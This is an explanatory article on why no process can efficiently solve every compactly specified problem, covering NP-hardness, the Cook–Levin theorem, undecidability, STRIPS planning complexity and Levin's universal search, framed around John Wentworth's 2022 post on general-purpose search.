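# Computational limits on general-purpose search: why no process can solve every compactly specifiable problem

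## What is general-purpose search, and what is said about its limits?

General-purpose search is problem-solving in which one process accepts many different problems and returns a plan for each. A route planner that takes any start and destination is slightly general, and a person who can organise both a wedding and a budget is much more so. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, sets limits on how general such a process can be.

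John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), discussed general-purpose search and its limits in August 2022. Writing as johnswentworth in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), he defined it as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range of possible ones and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. He also argued that training tends to produce AI systems that search in this way, but the definition does not depend on that argument.

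Wentworth qualified the definition by writing that a general-purpose search process need not solve every possible problem, or even every problem that one can specify compactly, because that "would be NP-Hard (almost by definition)". Roughly, a fast method for an NP-hard problem would also yield fast methods for thousands of well-known puzzles, and nobody has found a fast method for any of the hardest of those. He asked only for a process that handles a broad range of problems, ideally in some realistic environment.

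### What counts as search

Wentworth started from the example of an acquaintance whose job, over a couple of years, required him to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas, and settle neighbours' complaints at a party. He did most of these things only once, but decently. Wentworth focused on the planning and set aside the other parts of the job: gathering information, building and updating a model of the situation, carrying plans out, and noticing when a plan has to change. A system that is very good at search could therefore still ship the books to the wrong country because its address list was out of date. Likewise, a theorem about search applies directly to the planning and only indirectly to the rest.

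The property he cared about most is that such a process is retargetable, meaning it pursues a different goal when given a different specification. This also lets the process call itself on subproblems. A planner looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can call itself to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, changing only the endpoints.

Many of the people Wentworth had been talking to pictured search as "babble and prune", which means generating whole candidate plans and throwing out the bad ones. He thought this described human planning poorly. Someone fitting in a trip to the grocery store notices that her calendar is tight and shops are plentiful, so she finds a free hour first and then picks a shop nearby. Then she remembers the frozen food and moves the trip to the end of the day, when she will be going straight home. She never lists complete trips, and standard route-finding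 algorithms don't list complete routes either. They solve for stretches of road between intermediate cities, and one of them, A*, also uses a heuristic (a rule that guides or shortens a search without guaranteeing success on every input) to decide which stretches to focus on.

In the comments under the post, Leon Lang pointed out to Wentworth that a program which displays the open shops must still search its database to find them, which involves some babbling. Wentworth agreed that babbling is fine on a small subproblem, but said it scales terribly as the number of dimensions grows, so most of the work lies in breaking a large problem into small ones. That seems right as an account of efficient planning, but it doesn't avoid the limits, because NP-hardness is a property of problems and applies to any method of solving them, whether or not the method generates complete plans and discards them.

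Oliver Sourbut raised a different objection, that the definition includes too much. Fitting a line to data by inverting a matrix takes in a problem and returns the best answer, but he would not call that search unless the process also weighs proposals against each other. Including such methods matters little for the question of limits, since a limit on everything that turns specifications into plans also applies to whatever Sourbut would call search. His objection does show how much the definition depends on the meaning of "fairly broad". Line-fitting satisfies the definition if many data sets count as a broad range of problems, but not if the range must also include problems like planning a wedding.

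### Checking a plan and finding one

To state the limits exactly, we first need to define a specification. MIT's *Lecture 24* (2009), from a course on algorithms, defines a search problem as a set of valid inputs and an algorithm that checks whether a proposed solution to a given input is valid. Here, a specification is a single instance of such a problem, written out in full as a checking program, the data it works on, and a time limit. A plan counts as a solution if the checker accepts it within the time limit. Without the limit, a checker could run for centuries or forever without showing whether the plan had passed.

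Goals that can be met to different degrees can be framed the same way. To search for a plan that scores well, we include a minimum score in the data, and the checker compares the plan's score with it. To find the best plan, we raise or lower the minimum and search again. The MIT notes use this method, halving the range of possible minimums each time, to show that finding the best solution and finding one above a given score are essentially the same problem.

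A small puzzle shows how checking and finding come apart. Here are eight numbers:

17, 24, 39, 46, 58, 71, 83, 95

The problem is to choose some of the eight numbers, using each at most once, so that they add up to exactly 200. The checker is a few lines of code that add the chosen numbers and compare the total with 200. The data are the eight numbers and the target, and a limit of a thousand steps is ample. The proposal 46, 71 and 83 passes, and checking it takes two additions.

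Finding that proposal takes more work. Each number can be included or left out, so there are $2^8$, or 256, possible selections, and only this one works. A natural heuristic is to go down from the largest number and take each one that still fits. This selects 95, 83 and 17, for a total of 195, and then nothing else fits. That would be a good result if the goal were to get as close to 200 as possible without going over, but it is wrong here because the puzzle requires exactly 200.

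The whole specification fits in a short paragraph, and it would still fit on a page with fifty numbers instead of eight. A problem is compactly specifiable if its specification is short like this one, no matter how hard its solution is to find. Wentworth's disclaimer is about the class of all such problems.

### How running time grows

Adding a ninth number to the puzzle doubles the number of possible selections to 512, but checking one takes at most one more addition. Complexity theorists study such differences in growth. They focus on how the number of steps rises with the size of the input, usually written $n$, much more than on how long any single case takes. The table compares a method that takes $n^3$ steps with one that takes $2^n$, on a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

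| Input size $n$ | Time for $n^3$ steps | Time for $2^n$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | 125 microseconds | about 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | about 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps the $n^3$ method much more than the $2^n$ method. On a machine a thousand times as fast, the $n^3$ method can handle inputs ten times as large in the same time, while the $2^n$ method can handle only about ten more items, which raises a limit of 50 items to about 60.

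An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Theorists use this as their definition of "feasible". Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concedes that an algorithm taking $1.00000001^n$ steps would be far faster in practice than one taking $n^{10000}$. He defends the convention partly because polynomial-time methods have so often turned out to be the practical ones, and partly because it is convenient. Changing the details of the machine or the way the input is written down rarely changes which problems count as feasible. A polynomial-time algorithm that calls another as a subroutine also stays polynomial, which suits search methods that call themselves on subproblems.

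The $2^n$ column shows how long one method takes, and a cleverer method may be faster. For the number puzzle, which computer scientists call Subset Sum, a faster method splits the numbers into two halves, lists the possible totals of each half, and looks for one total from each list that together make the target. With eight numbers, that means two lists of 16 totals instead of 256 selections. The time grows roughly as $2^{n/2}$, so the search takes 13 days for a hundred numbers and 40 trillion years for two hundred.

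Nobody has proved that methods of this sort cannot be beaten, and researchers recently had to give up one assumption of that kind. The exponential-time hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT needs time of the form $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false with an algorithm that takes about $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$. The algorithm is still far slower than any polynomial-time algorithm. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), writes that it gives nothing new for Subset Sum, or for the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a list of cities,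 where the best methods still take roughly $2^n$ steps.

### P, NP and NP-hard

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, the problem of whether some numbers in a list add up to 200 is in NP, because finding 46, 71 and 83 in the list would prove a "yes". NP includes every yes-or-no problem in P, because a computer can check the answer to such a problem by solving it, so the letters do not stand for "non-polynomial".

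For this puzzle, a device that only says whether a solution exists is almost as useful as one that finds the solution. One could cross out the 17, ask whether the remaining numbers still contain a solution, restore the 17 only if they do not, and then do the same with the 24 and each number after it. After eight questions, exactly the three numbers wanted would remain.

NP includes much more than puzzles. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), also by Fortnow, gives the example of an employee at Meta whose boss wants 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. NP also includes the search for mathematical proofs of limited length. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann that Aaronson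 discusses, Kurt Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols. A computer can check a proposed proof line by line, but trying every string of 1,000 binary symbols would take longer than the stars will last. Gödel wrote that a machine that needed only about $n$ or $n^2$ steps would have "consequences of the greatest magnitude", since it could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions.

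Theorists use reductions to compare the difficulty of two problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B translates any case of A into a case of B, and a solution of B back into a solution of A, so anyone who can solve B can also solve A. For example, someone who has to split a pile of weights into two piles of equal total can use a solver for the number puzzle. She sets the target at half the total weight, and the numbers the solver selects form one pile while the rest form the other.

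A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Subset Sum, the travelling salesman problem and the general form of the 300-friends problem are all NP-hard. Problems that are both NP-hard and in NP are called NP-complete, and there are tens of thousands of them, each reducible to every other. The proof that solving every compactly specified problem is NP-hard is short, which is why Wentworth could write "almost by definition".

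NP-hardness is thus a comparison, and it rules out a fast method only if P and NP are different classes. Most computer scientists believe they are, as Basu and Sabin report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (2026), but no one has proved it. Fortnow firmly believes the classes differ but expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson put his confidence that they differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis was disproved, then raised it a point after Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that for the first time he felt a proof was "not far".

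All these definitions concern the worst case, meaning performance on the hardest input of each length. A problem is in P only if a single algorithm is fast on every input, and a problem can be NP-hard even if most of the inputs people meet are easy. In the number puzzle, for example, a hundred two-digit numbers add up to at most 9,900, so a computer can fill in a table of the totals they can reach almost at once. The puzzle can be hard only when the numbers have many digits, and plenty of those cases are easy too. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that he tells his students NP-completeness used to be a reason to give up and is now a reason to try other approaches, because good tools often solve or closely approximate the cases that come up in practice.

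Wentworth's requirement that the process solve all compactly specifiable problems concerns the worst case, so the process would fail it if it were always too slow on even one family of short specifications. His other requirement, that the process handle a broad range of problems in a realistic environment, concerns the problems that actually arise there, and NP-hardness alone does not establish how hard those are.

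## Why is it NP-hard to solve every compactly specified problem?

Wentworth could write "almost by definition" because NP and specifications are defined in nearly the same way. A problem is in NP if a computer can check its solutions in polynomial time, and a specification is a checking program with its data and a time limit. Each problem in NP is easy to write as a specification, so a process that solves every specification also solves every problem in NP.

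### The bounded halting problem

Theorists call the task of solving every specification the bounded halting problem. Its input is a checking program M, some data x, and a time limit t. The question is whether M, given x, accepts any plan within t steps. In the number puzzle, M is the program that adds up the chosen numbers, x is the eight numbers and the target of 200, and t is 1,000. The answer is yes, because M accepts 46, 71 and 83.

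We write the time limit as a row of t marks, so a limit of 1,000 steps takes up 1,000 symbols. The input is then at least as long as the number of steps M may take, so checking a plan takes little time relative to the length of the input. Writing the limit in ordinary digits, or leaving it out, makes the problem much harder. In *Average-Case Complexity*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) define the problem using a machine that may guess as it runs, and they note that the problem is NP-complete. Their version is equivalent to ours because the plan is a list of the machine's guesses.

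To see why it is NP-hard, take any problem in NP, such as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. By the definition of NP, this problem has a checking program V whose running time is at most some fixed power of the length of the data. Suppose that V takes at most $n^3$ steps on data of length $n$. We can then turn any case of the problem into a specification:

1. Copy out V as the checker.
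2. Copy out the data.
3. Write $n^3$ marks as the time limit.

A plan that passes this specification exists exactly when the original problem has a solution. The copying takes polynomial time, so this is a polynomial-time reduction. V is the same in every case, and only the data and the marks grow. The argument doesn't depend on Facebook, so it applies to every problem in NP.

The bounded halting problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed plan by running M on it for t steps. The plan need not be longer than t symbols, since M cannot read more than that in t steps.

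General-purpose search has to find a plan, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. If we had a fast process that returned a plan whenever one existed, we could run M on its output and answer "yes" if M accepted and "no" otherwise.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven problems, including P versus NP. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls joking with colleagues that anyone who proved P = NP would collect all seven million. If M is a program that checks mathematical proofs, a fast solver for bounded halting could find the other six proofs, provided they were short enough.

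### Turning a checker into a formula

Bounded halting allows any program as the checker, but the problem remains NP-hard even when the only checker allowed is a simple one that tests whether a list of true-or-false values makes a logical formula true. Stephen Cook published this result, known as the Cook–Levin theorem, in 1971, and Leonid Levin discovered it independently.

The formula is a list of clauses. Each clause gives alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false", and at least one alternative in every clause must hold. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of finding values that satisfy all the clauses. In 3-SAT, each clause has three alternatives.

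Cook and Levin's idea was to describe an entire run of the checker in a formula. Imagine a table with one row for each step of M's run and one column for each cell of its memory. Each row is a snapshot of the memory, with a note of which cell M is reading and which instruction it is carrying out. M can reach only about t cells in t steps, so a limit of 1,000 steps gives a table with around a million entries. For each entry and each symbol that it could hold, we introduce a variable that is true if the entry holds that symbol. The clauses then require that:

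- every entry holds exactly one symbol
- the first row holds the data x, with the cells for the plan left free
- every later entry follows by M's rules from the entry directly above it and that entry's two neighbours
- M accepts somewhere in the table.

The rule about neighbours works because M changes only the cell it is reading and moves at most one cell per step. Each clause therefore involves only a few variables, however long the run is.

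Values that satisfy the formula give a complete record of a run in which M accepts, with the plan in the first row. If M rejects every plan, no such record exists, so the formula has no solution. A computer can write out the formula in polynomial time without knowing whether a solution exists. It can also break long clauses into shorter ones by adding variables, which is why 3-SAT is also NP-complete.

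### Colouring a map

We rarely need the whole table for a particular problem, because we can usually write the clauses directly. One example is colouring each country on a map of Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands red, green or blue so that no two neighbours have the same colour. Every pair of these countries shares a border except Luxembourg and the Netherlands, which makes five borders.

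We need 12 yes-or-no variables, one for each combination of a country and a colour, such as "Belgium is red". The rules become 31 clauses.

| Rule | Example of a clause | Number of clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Each country has at least one colour | Belgium is red, or Belgium is green, or Belgium is blue | 4 |
| Each country has at most one colour | Belgium is not red, or Belgium is not green | 4 × 3 = 12 |
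| Neighbours have different colours | Belgium is not red, or Germany is not red | 5 × 3 = 15 |

Six of the $2^{12}$, or 4,096, ways to set the variables satisfy every clause. Belgium can have any of the three colours and Germany either of the other two, so Luxembourg and the Netherlands must both take the remaining colour.

If we replace the Netherlands with France, the map has six borders and the formula has 34 clauses. All four countries now border one another, so they need four different colours, and no setting of the variables satisfies the formula.

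### Recovering the plan from yes-or-no answers

Suppose a SAT solver only reports whether a formula has a solution. We can still use it to colour the original map. We first give it the 31 clauses, and it returns "yes". Then we add the clause "Belgium is red" and run it again. It still returns "yes", so we keep that clause. Adding either "Belgium is green" or "Belgium is blue" now gives "no", so we set both variables to false.

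We go through the other countries in the same way. Germany cannot be red, but it can be green, so we make it green. For Luxembourg and the Netherlands, the solver answers "no" to red and green and "yes" to blue. After the initial question and 12 more, every variable has a value and we have a complete colouring.

We used this method to cross out numbers in the puzzle, and the Cook–Levin theorem extends it to every specification. We translate the checker into a formula and ask about the variables in the first row that stand for the plan. A formula with $n$ variables takes at most $n + 1$ questions, so if the yes-or-no solver runs in polynomial time, so does the whole search. If the solver sometimes makes mistakes, the plan may be wrong, but we can detect that by running the original checker on it.

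### Whether P differs from NP

A polynomial-time process that solves every specification exists if and only if P = NP. The reductions above do not settle whether P = NP, and the question was still open when Basu and Sabin wrote about it on 28 November 2026.

In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier on why he believed that P and NP differ. One reason was that many people had looked for a fast method for SAT and failed. He found it more persuasive that a fast method for SAT would give fast methods for everything in NP, since that much power is a reason to doubt that such a method exists. The argument from failed attempts looks weaker now, because many people had also failed to refute the exponential-time hypothesis before AI models did.

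Proving that P and NP differ is hard partly because three theorems, which Maier (2026) points to in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, rule out whole families of proof techniques. One, by Baker, Gill and Solovay, excludes any argument that would still work if every computer had the same extra device for instantly answering some fixed kind of question, because P and NP are equal with some such devices and differ with others. Maier was writing about a public project in which 117 AI agents had produced 457 computer-checked lemmas in about twenty hours. He saw no sign in those numbers that an answer was closer.

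Aaronson has better evidence for his recent optimism. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. They showed that calculating the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Their proofs end with diagonalisation, an old technique that should avoid one of the known barriers. The next day OpenAI proved a lower bound on the time needed to multiply matrices, a problem Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Neither result proves P ≠ NP, but both show that AI models can now prove lower bounds that people had failed to prove for decades.

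Neither answer would settle whether these problems can be solved in practice. If P = NP, the polynomial might be something like $n^{100}$, which is too slow even for small inputs. Nicky Mouha, a cryptographer whom Basu and Sabin interviewed, said that most cryptography would then be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice". If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time process fails on some specifications, but a process that takes slightly longer than polynomial time might still solve them all. For example, $n^{\log_2 n}$ eventually outgrows every polynomial, but at $n = 50$ the machine in the earlier table would run that many steps in about four seconds, compared with 13 days for $2^n$ steps.

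### How slow the worst case must be

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption about how slow a solver has to be. It implies, for instance, that no method of finding $k$ mutual friends among $n$ people can be much faster than trying every group of $k$.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens (the short pieces of text that such models produce). Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since given an elementary 18-page proof that the hypothesis is false, according to *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) by the consultant John D. Cook. The lower bounds that researchers had derived from the hypothesis may still be true, as Fortnow points out on Computational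 Complexity, but they need other support.

The new algorithms do not solve every specification faster, because turning a checker into a formula can add a huge number of variables. Suppose a plan has 50 yes-or-no choices and the checker may take 1,000 steps. Trying every plan means running the checker $2^{50}$ times. The Cook–Levin formula has more than a million variables, so even an algorithm that took $2^{n/10}$ steps on $n$ variables could need over $2^{100{,}000}$ steps. Fortnow notes that speeding up all of NP in this way would require an algorithm for 3-SAT whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$, and the new algorithms fall far short of that.

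A weaker assumption has survived. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis in 1990, and *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states it as follows. For every fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, no deterministic algorithm solves SAT on formulas of $L$ bits in time

$$O\left(2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}\right).$$

This allows an algorithm to cut the exponent from $L$ to $L/10$, or even to $L/\log L$, but not to $L^{0.9}$ or $\sqrt{L}$. The new algorithms are consistent with the hypothesis because they divide the exponent by a quantity that grows more slowly than any fixed power of the input size. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to a similar statement about 3-SAT, with the number of variables in place of $L$. They also show that lower bounds can still be derived from it by the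 usual reductions.

The time needed to check a proposed solution to a formula grows only slightly faster than the formula's length, so a formula can be turned into a specification for general-purpose search that is not much longer. So if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no deterministic process can solve every specification of length $N$ in, for example, $2^{N^{0.99}}$ steps. Trying every plan takes at most roughly $2^N$ steps. Another process could still be enormously faster, but it could not reduce the exponent to a smaller power of $N$.

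### Single problems, fixed sizes and success rates

NP-hardness is a property of an infinite family of problems, so no single specification can be NP-hard. A program that just prints "Belgium red, Germany green, Luxembourg and the Netherlands blue" solves our map immediately. An equally trivial program exists for every specification that has a solution, although we may not know which one. Specifications up to a fixed size can't be NP-hard as a group either. In principle, a finite table could list a solution to every solvable specification of up to 1,000 symbols. Nobody could build that table, but NP-hardness isn't the reason, because it concerns how running time grows as specifications get longer without limit.

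The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis shows that a better growth rate may not make an algorithm faster in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this general type gain nothing on 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables. The observable universe contains about $2^{266}$ atoms, so the AI models refuted a conjecture about growth rates without speeding up the solution of any formula that anyone could write down. Likewise, a lower bound on growth could be true even if every formula of practical size were easy to solve.

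People often overlook this when they apply complexity theory to everyday tasks. The essay *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* gives the example of someone with eight errands to run around town, and claims that finding out whether a route can be improved "requires exponential time". But eight errands have only 40,320 possible orders, and a computer can try them all in a fraction of a second. Its larger example, with 15 stops, has more than a trillion orders, but the standard method, whose number of steps grows roughly as $2^n$, needs only a few million steps. Nor has anyone proved that NP-hard problems take exponential time in general, and even P ≠ NP would not imply it.

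NP-hardness does not limit how often a process can succeed, either. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that if a problem is hard in the worst case, every efficient algorithm makes infinitely many mistakes. That could mean one mistake at each input length. There are $2^{1000}$ binary inputs of length 1,000, so an algorithm that failed on only one of them would almost never fail on an input chosen at random. P ≠ NP is not known to settle whether real algorithms can do nearly as well on random inputs.

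Deciding whether a statement has a proof of a given length is NP-complete, but AI models can prove a great many statements without a fast method that works for all of them. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his own informal proofs. By November 2026 he was writing on Computational Complexity that AI models were finding the proofs themselves.

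## Is solving everything impossible, or only slow?

The bounded halting problem is NP-complete because we wrote its time limit as a row of marks, so a specification that allows a long check must itself be long. In ordinary digits, a limit of 1,000 takes four symbols and a limit of $10^{30}$ takes 31. If we leave the limit out, a check may run forever. Wentworth's remark that solving every compactly specified problem is NP-hard holds in all these cases, since a problem harder than everything in NP is still NP-hard. But with the limit in digits, or with no limit, we can prove much stronger results without assuming that P ≠ NP.

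### A time limit in digits

Each extra digit in the limit multiplies the permitted number of steps by ten, so a specification of length $n$ can allow a check of roughly $10^n$ steps, and the plan can be that long too. We can still turn other problems into specifications by copying out the checker, the data and the limit, and this now works even for problems whose solutions take exponential time to check. These problems make up the class NEXPTIME (nondeterministic exponential time), and bounded halting with the limit written in digits is NEXPTIME-complete.

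No polynomial-time process can solve all these specifications. To see why, suppose that a process Q could. For any program p whose text is $n$ symbols long, we can specify the problem of deciding whether p accepts its own text within $2^n$ steps. The checker runs p on its own text for $2^n$ steps, then accepts the plan "yes" if p has accepted and the plan "no" if it hasn't, so exactly one of these plans passes. The specification is not much longer than p, because the step limit takes only about $n$ digits to write, so Q finds the right plan quickly.

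Now we use Q to write a program C. Given the text of p, C builds the specification and runs Q on it. C rejects if Q returns "yes" and accepts if Q returns "no". C runs in polynomial time, which is less than $2^n$ steps when $n$ is large, and we can pad C with idle text until it is long enough. Then we give C its own text. If C accepts, the right plan is "yes", so Q returns "yes" and C rejects. If C rejects, the right plan is "no", so Q returns "no" and C accepts. Both cases are contradictions, so Q cannot exist. No polynomial-time process finds the right plan for every specification, even though the plan is a single word that a coin toss would find half the time.

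This is diagonalisation, the technique at the end of the recent proofs about the permanent. Levin (2020), in *Fundamentals of Computing*, gives a general version, which he credits to work by Tseitin in 1956, and concludes that the problem with a limit of $2^n$ steps takes exponential time. The argument works because $2^n$ steps are enough for C to run Q. If we write the limit as $t$ marks, Q may take $t^3$ steps, too many for C to finish within the limit, so the same argument does not settle whether P = NP.

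### No time limit

Without a limit, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case. Alan Turing proved the central result in 1936, showing that this is true of the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program, run on given data, ever stops.

Suppose a program H can always determine correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. We can use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D runs H to check whether p stops when run on its own text. If H outputs "yes", D loops forever, and if H outputs "no", D stops. Now run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have output "no", and if D loops forever, H must have output "yes". H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) pictures this as an endless table with a row for every program and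 a column for every input. D differs from each row on the diagonal, so it cannot be any of the programs in the table.

Suppose a checker accepts a number $t$ as a plan if the program p stops within $t$ steps. A search process that always finished, and returned a plan whenever there was one, would solve the halting problem. We could run p for the number of steps it returned, and if p had not stopped by then, it never would.

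A process that is allowed to run forever can try $t = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, and if p ever stops, it will eventually detect this. The same approach works for any checker, even one that loops forever on some plans. We run the checker on the first plan for one step, then on the first two plans for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on. If some plan passes, we will eventually find one that does.

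We have no general way to know when to give up on a program p that is still running. No computable formula can give a time limit that is long enough for every program that eventually halts. If one did, we could run p for that long, and if it had not stopped by then, we would know that it never would. Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

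Faster computers do not help, because the argument does not depend on speed. Bédard describes an imaginary exception called the Zeno machine, which takes half a second for its first step, a quarter for the next, an eighth for the next, and so on, finishing infinitely many steps in one second. It could compute things that no ordinary computer can, but we cannot build one under the laws of physics.

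### Planning and chess

The planning Wentworth had in mind is closer to a formal model called STRIPS, named after the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver of 1971. A situation is a list of conditions, each true or false, such as "the parcel is in the van". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which make some conditions true or false. The problem is to get from a starting situation to one that meets the goal.

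Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP. With 100 true-or-false conditions there are $2^{100}$ situations, so even the shortest plan could have an astronomical number of steps. Yet a computer can check whether a plan exists with a few kilobytes of memory. It picks a halfway situation and checks whether a plan of half the length leads there from the start. If so, it reuses the same memory to check whether another leads from there to the goal. It checks each half in the same way, until only single actions remain after about 100 halvings. The method never stores the whole plan, but trying every halfway situation takes an immense amount of time.

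Bylander found that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two effects and two preconditions, both requiring something to be true. It becomes NP-complete if actions can make conditions true but never false, because no useful plan then needs more steps than there are conditions. It becomes easy only under severe restrictions, as in a slightly modified version of stacking toy blocks, where the planner can always put every block on the table and then build the stacks it wants. Bylander stressed that these results hold for any kind of planner, including hierarchical ones. Breaking a large problem into small ones, as Wentworth recommended, may therefore help with many problems but does not remove the worst cases.

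The complexity of planning is unsettled even for very simple actions. If each action has one precondition and one effect, planning is NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it is in NP. It would be if the shortest plans always had polynomial length, since a computer could then check them in polynomial time. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS<sup>1</sup><sub>1</sub>*, used a SAT solver to look for sets of actions that force long plans. With six conditions, which allow 64 situations, the longest plan that any problem requires has 39 actions. Proving that took about two weeks on one processor core. With seven conditions, they found a problem that requires 50 actions but could not show that this was the maximum.

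Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, so deciding whether a STRIPS plan exists could still turn out to be easy. But some plans are too long to write out quickly. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of 64 discs from one peg to another takes at least $2^{64} - 1$ moves. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, point out that a computer can work out the number of moves quickly but needs exponential time to list them. At a billion moves a second, listing the moves for 64 discs would take almost 600 years. A short program could describe the same plan, so listing the moves is slow only because there are so many of them.

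Erol and colleagues also studied actions with variables, such as "move block x from y to z". One such action stands for many specific actions, so a short description can involve exponentially many conditions. If the input also gives a maximum number of steps, written in digits, deciding whether a plan exists within that limit is NEXPTIME-complete. Provably, then, no polynomial-time method solves this realistic planning problem. Function symbols let a planner name endlessly many objects, such as "the successor of x", "the successor of the successor of x" and so on. Adding them makes planning undecidable.

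In chess, a plan must include a reply to every move the opponent might make. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that determining who wins from an arbitrary position on an $n \times n$ board is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in exponential time. In this version, each side has one king, and the numbers of the other pieces grow with the board. Demaine and Hearn, who report the proof in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, call results of this kind some of the few "true lower bounds" in complexity theory, because they rule out every polynomial-time method without relying on an unproved assumption.

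A game designed by Levin shows how a small board can pose such a hard problem. One player claims that a program stops within $2^n$ steps, and the other disputes it. The program's run is represented by the table from the Cook–Levin proof, which has a row for each step. Each entry follows from three entries in the row before. The claimant states what those three entries are, and the challenger picks one to dispute. The claimant must then state the three entries behind that one, and so on back to the first row, which contains the data. If the original claim is true, the claimant wins by telling the truth. If it is false, at least one of the three stated entries must be false each time, and the challenger can follow the false entries back until one contradicts the data. Although the table has $2^n$ rows, the board needs to show only a row number, a column number and a few symbols. Working out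 who wins settles whether the program stops within $2^n$ steps, and settling that takes exponential time.

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein used a different game, in which players take turns changing the value of a variable in a logical formula. According to *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022), they represented each variable with a small group of chess pieces.

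| Problem | Difficulty | Have we proved that it takes more than polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded halting, limit in marks | NP-complete | No |
| Whether a STRIPS plan exists | PSPACE-complete | No |
| Chess on an $n \times n$ board | EXPTIME-complete | Yes |
| Bounded halting, limit in digits | NEXPTIME-complete | Yes |
| Halting with no limit | Undecidable | Yes, and no algorithm always answers correctly |

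Even if P = NP, the problems in the last three rows would not be easy. NEXPTIME would then equal EXPTIME, but EXPTIME would still be larger than P.

### Levin's universal search

Despite all this, a single process can solve every specification that has a solution. Levin described it in 1973, and it is simple enough to explain in a few lines:

1. Run every possible program at once on the specification.
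2. Give a program that is $\ell$ bits long a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the computing time.
3. Whenever a program produces an output, run the checker on it.
4. Stop when an output passes.

The shares must not add up to more than the whole, and they don't as long as no program's text is the beginning of another's. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 get shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1. Bédard's notes prove the general rule, known as Kraft's inequality. Programs that loop forever or produce nonsense do no harm, because each program uses only its own share and the checker rejects nonsense.

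*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a variant of the process in which one computer can run infinitely many programs. Program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second one of the remaining steps, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4.

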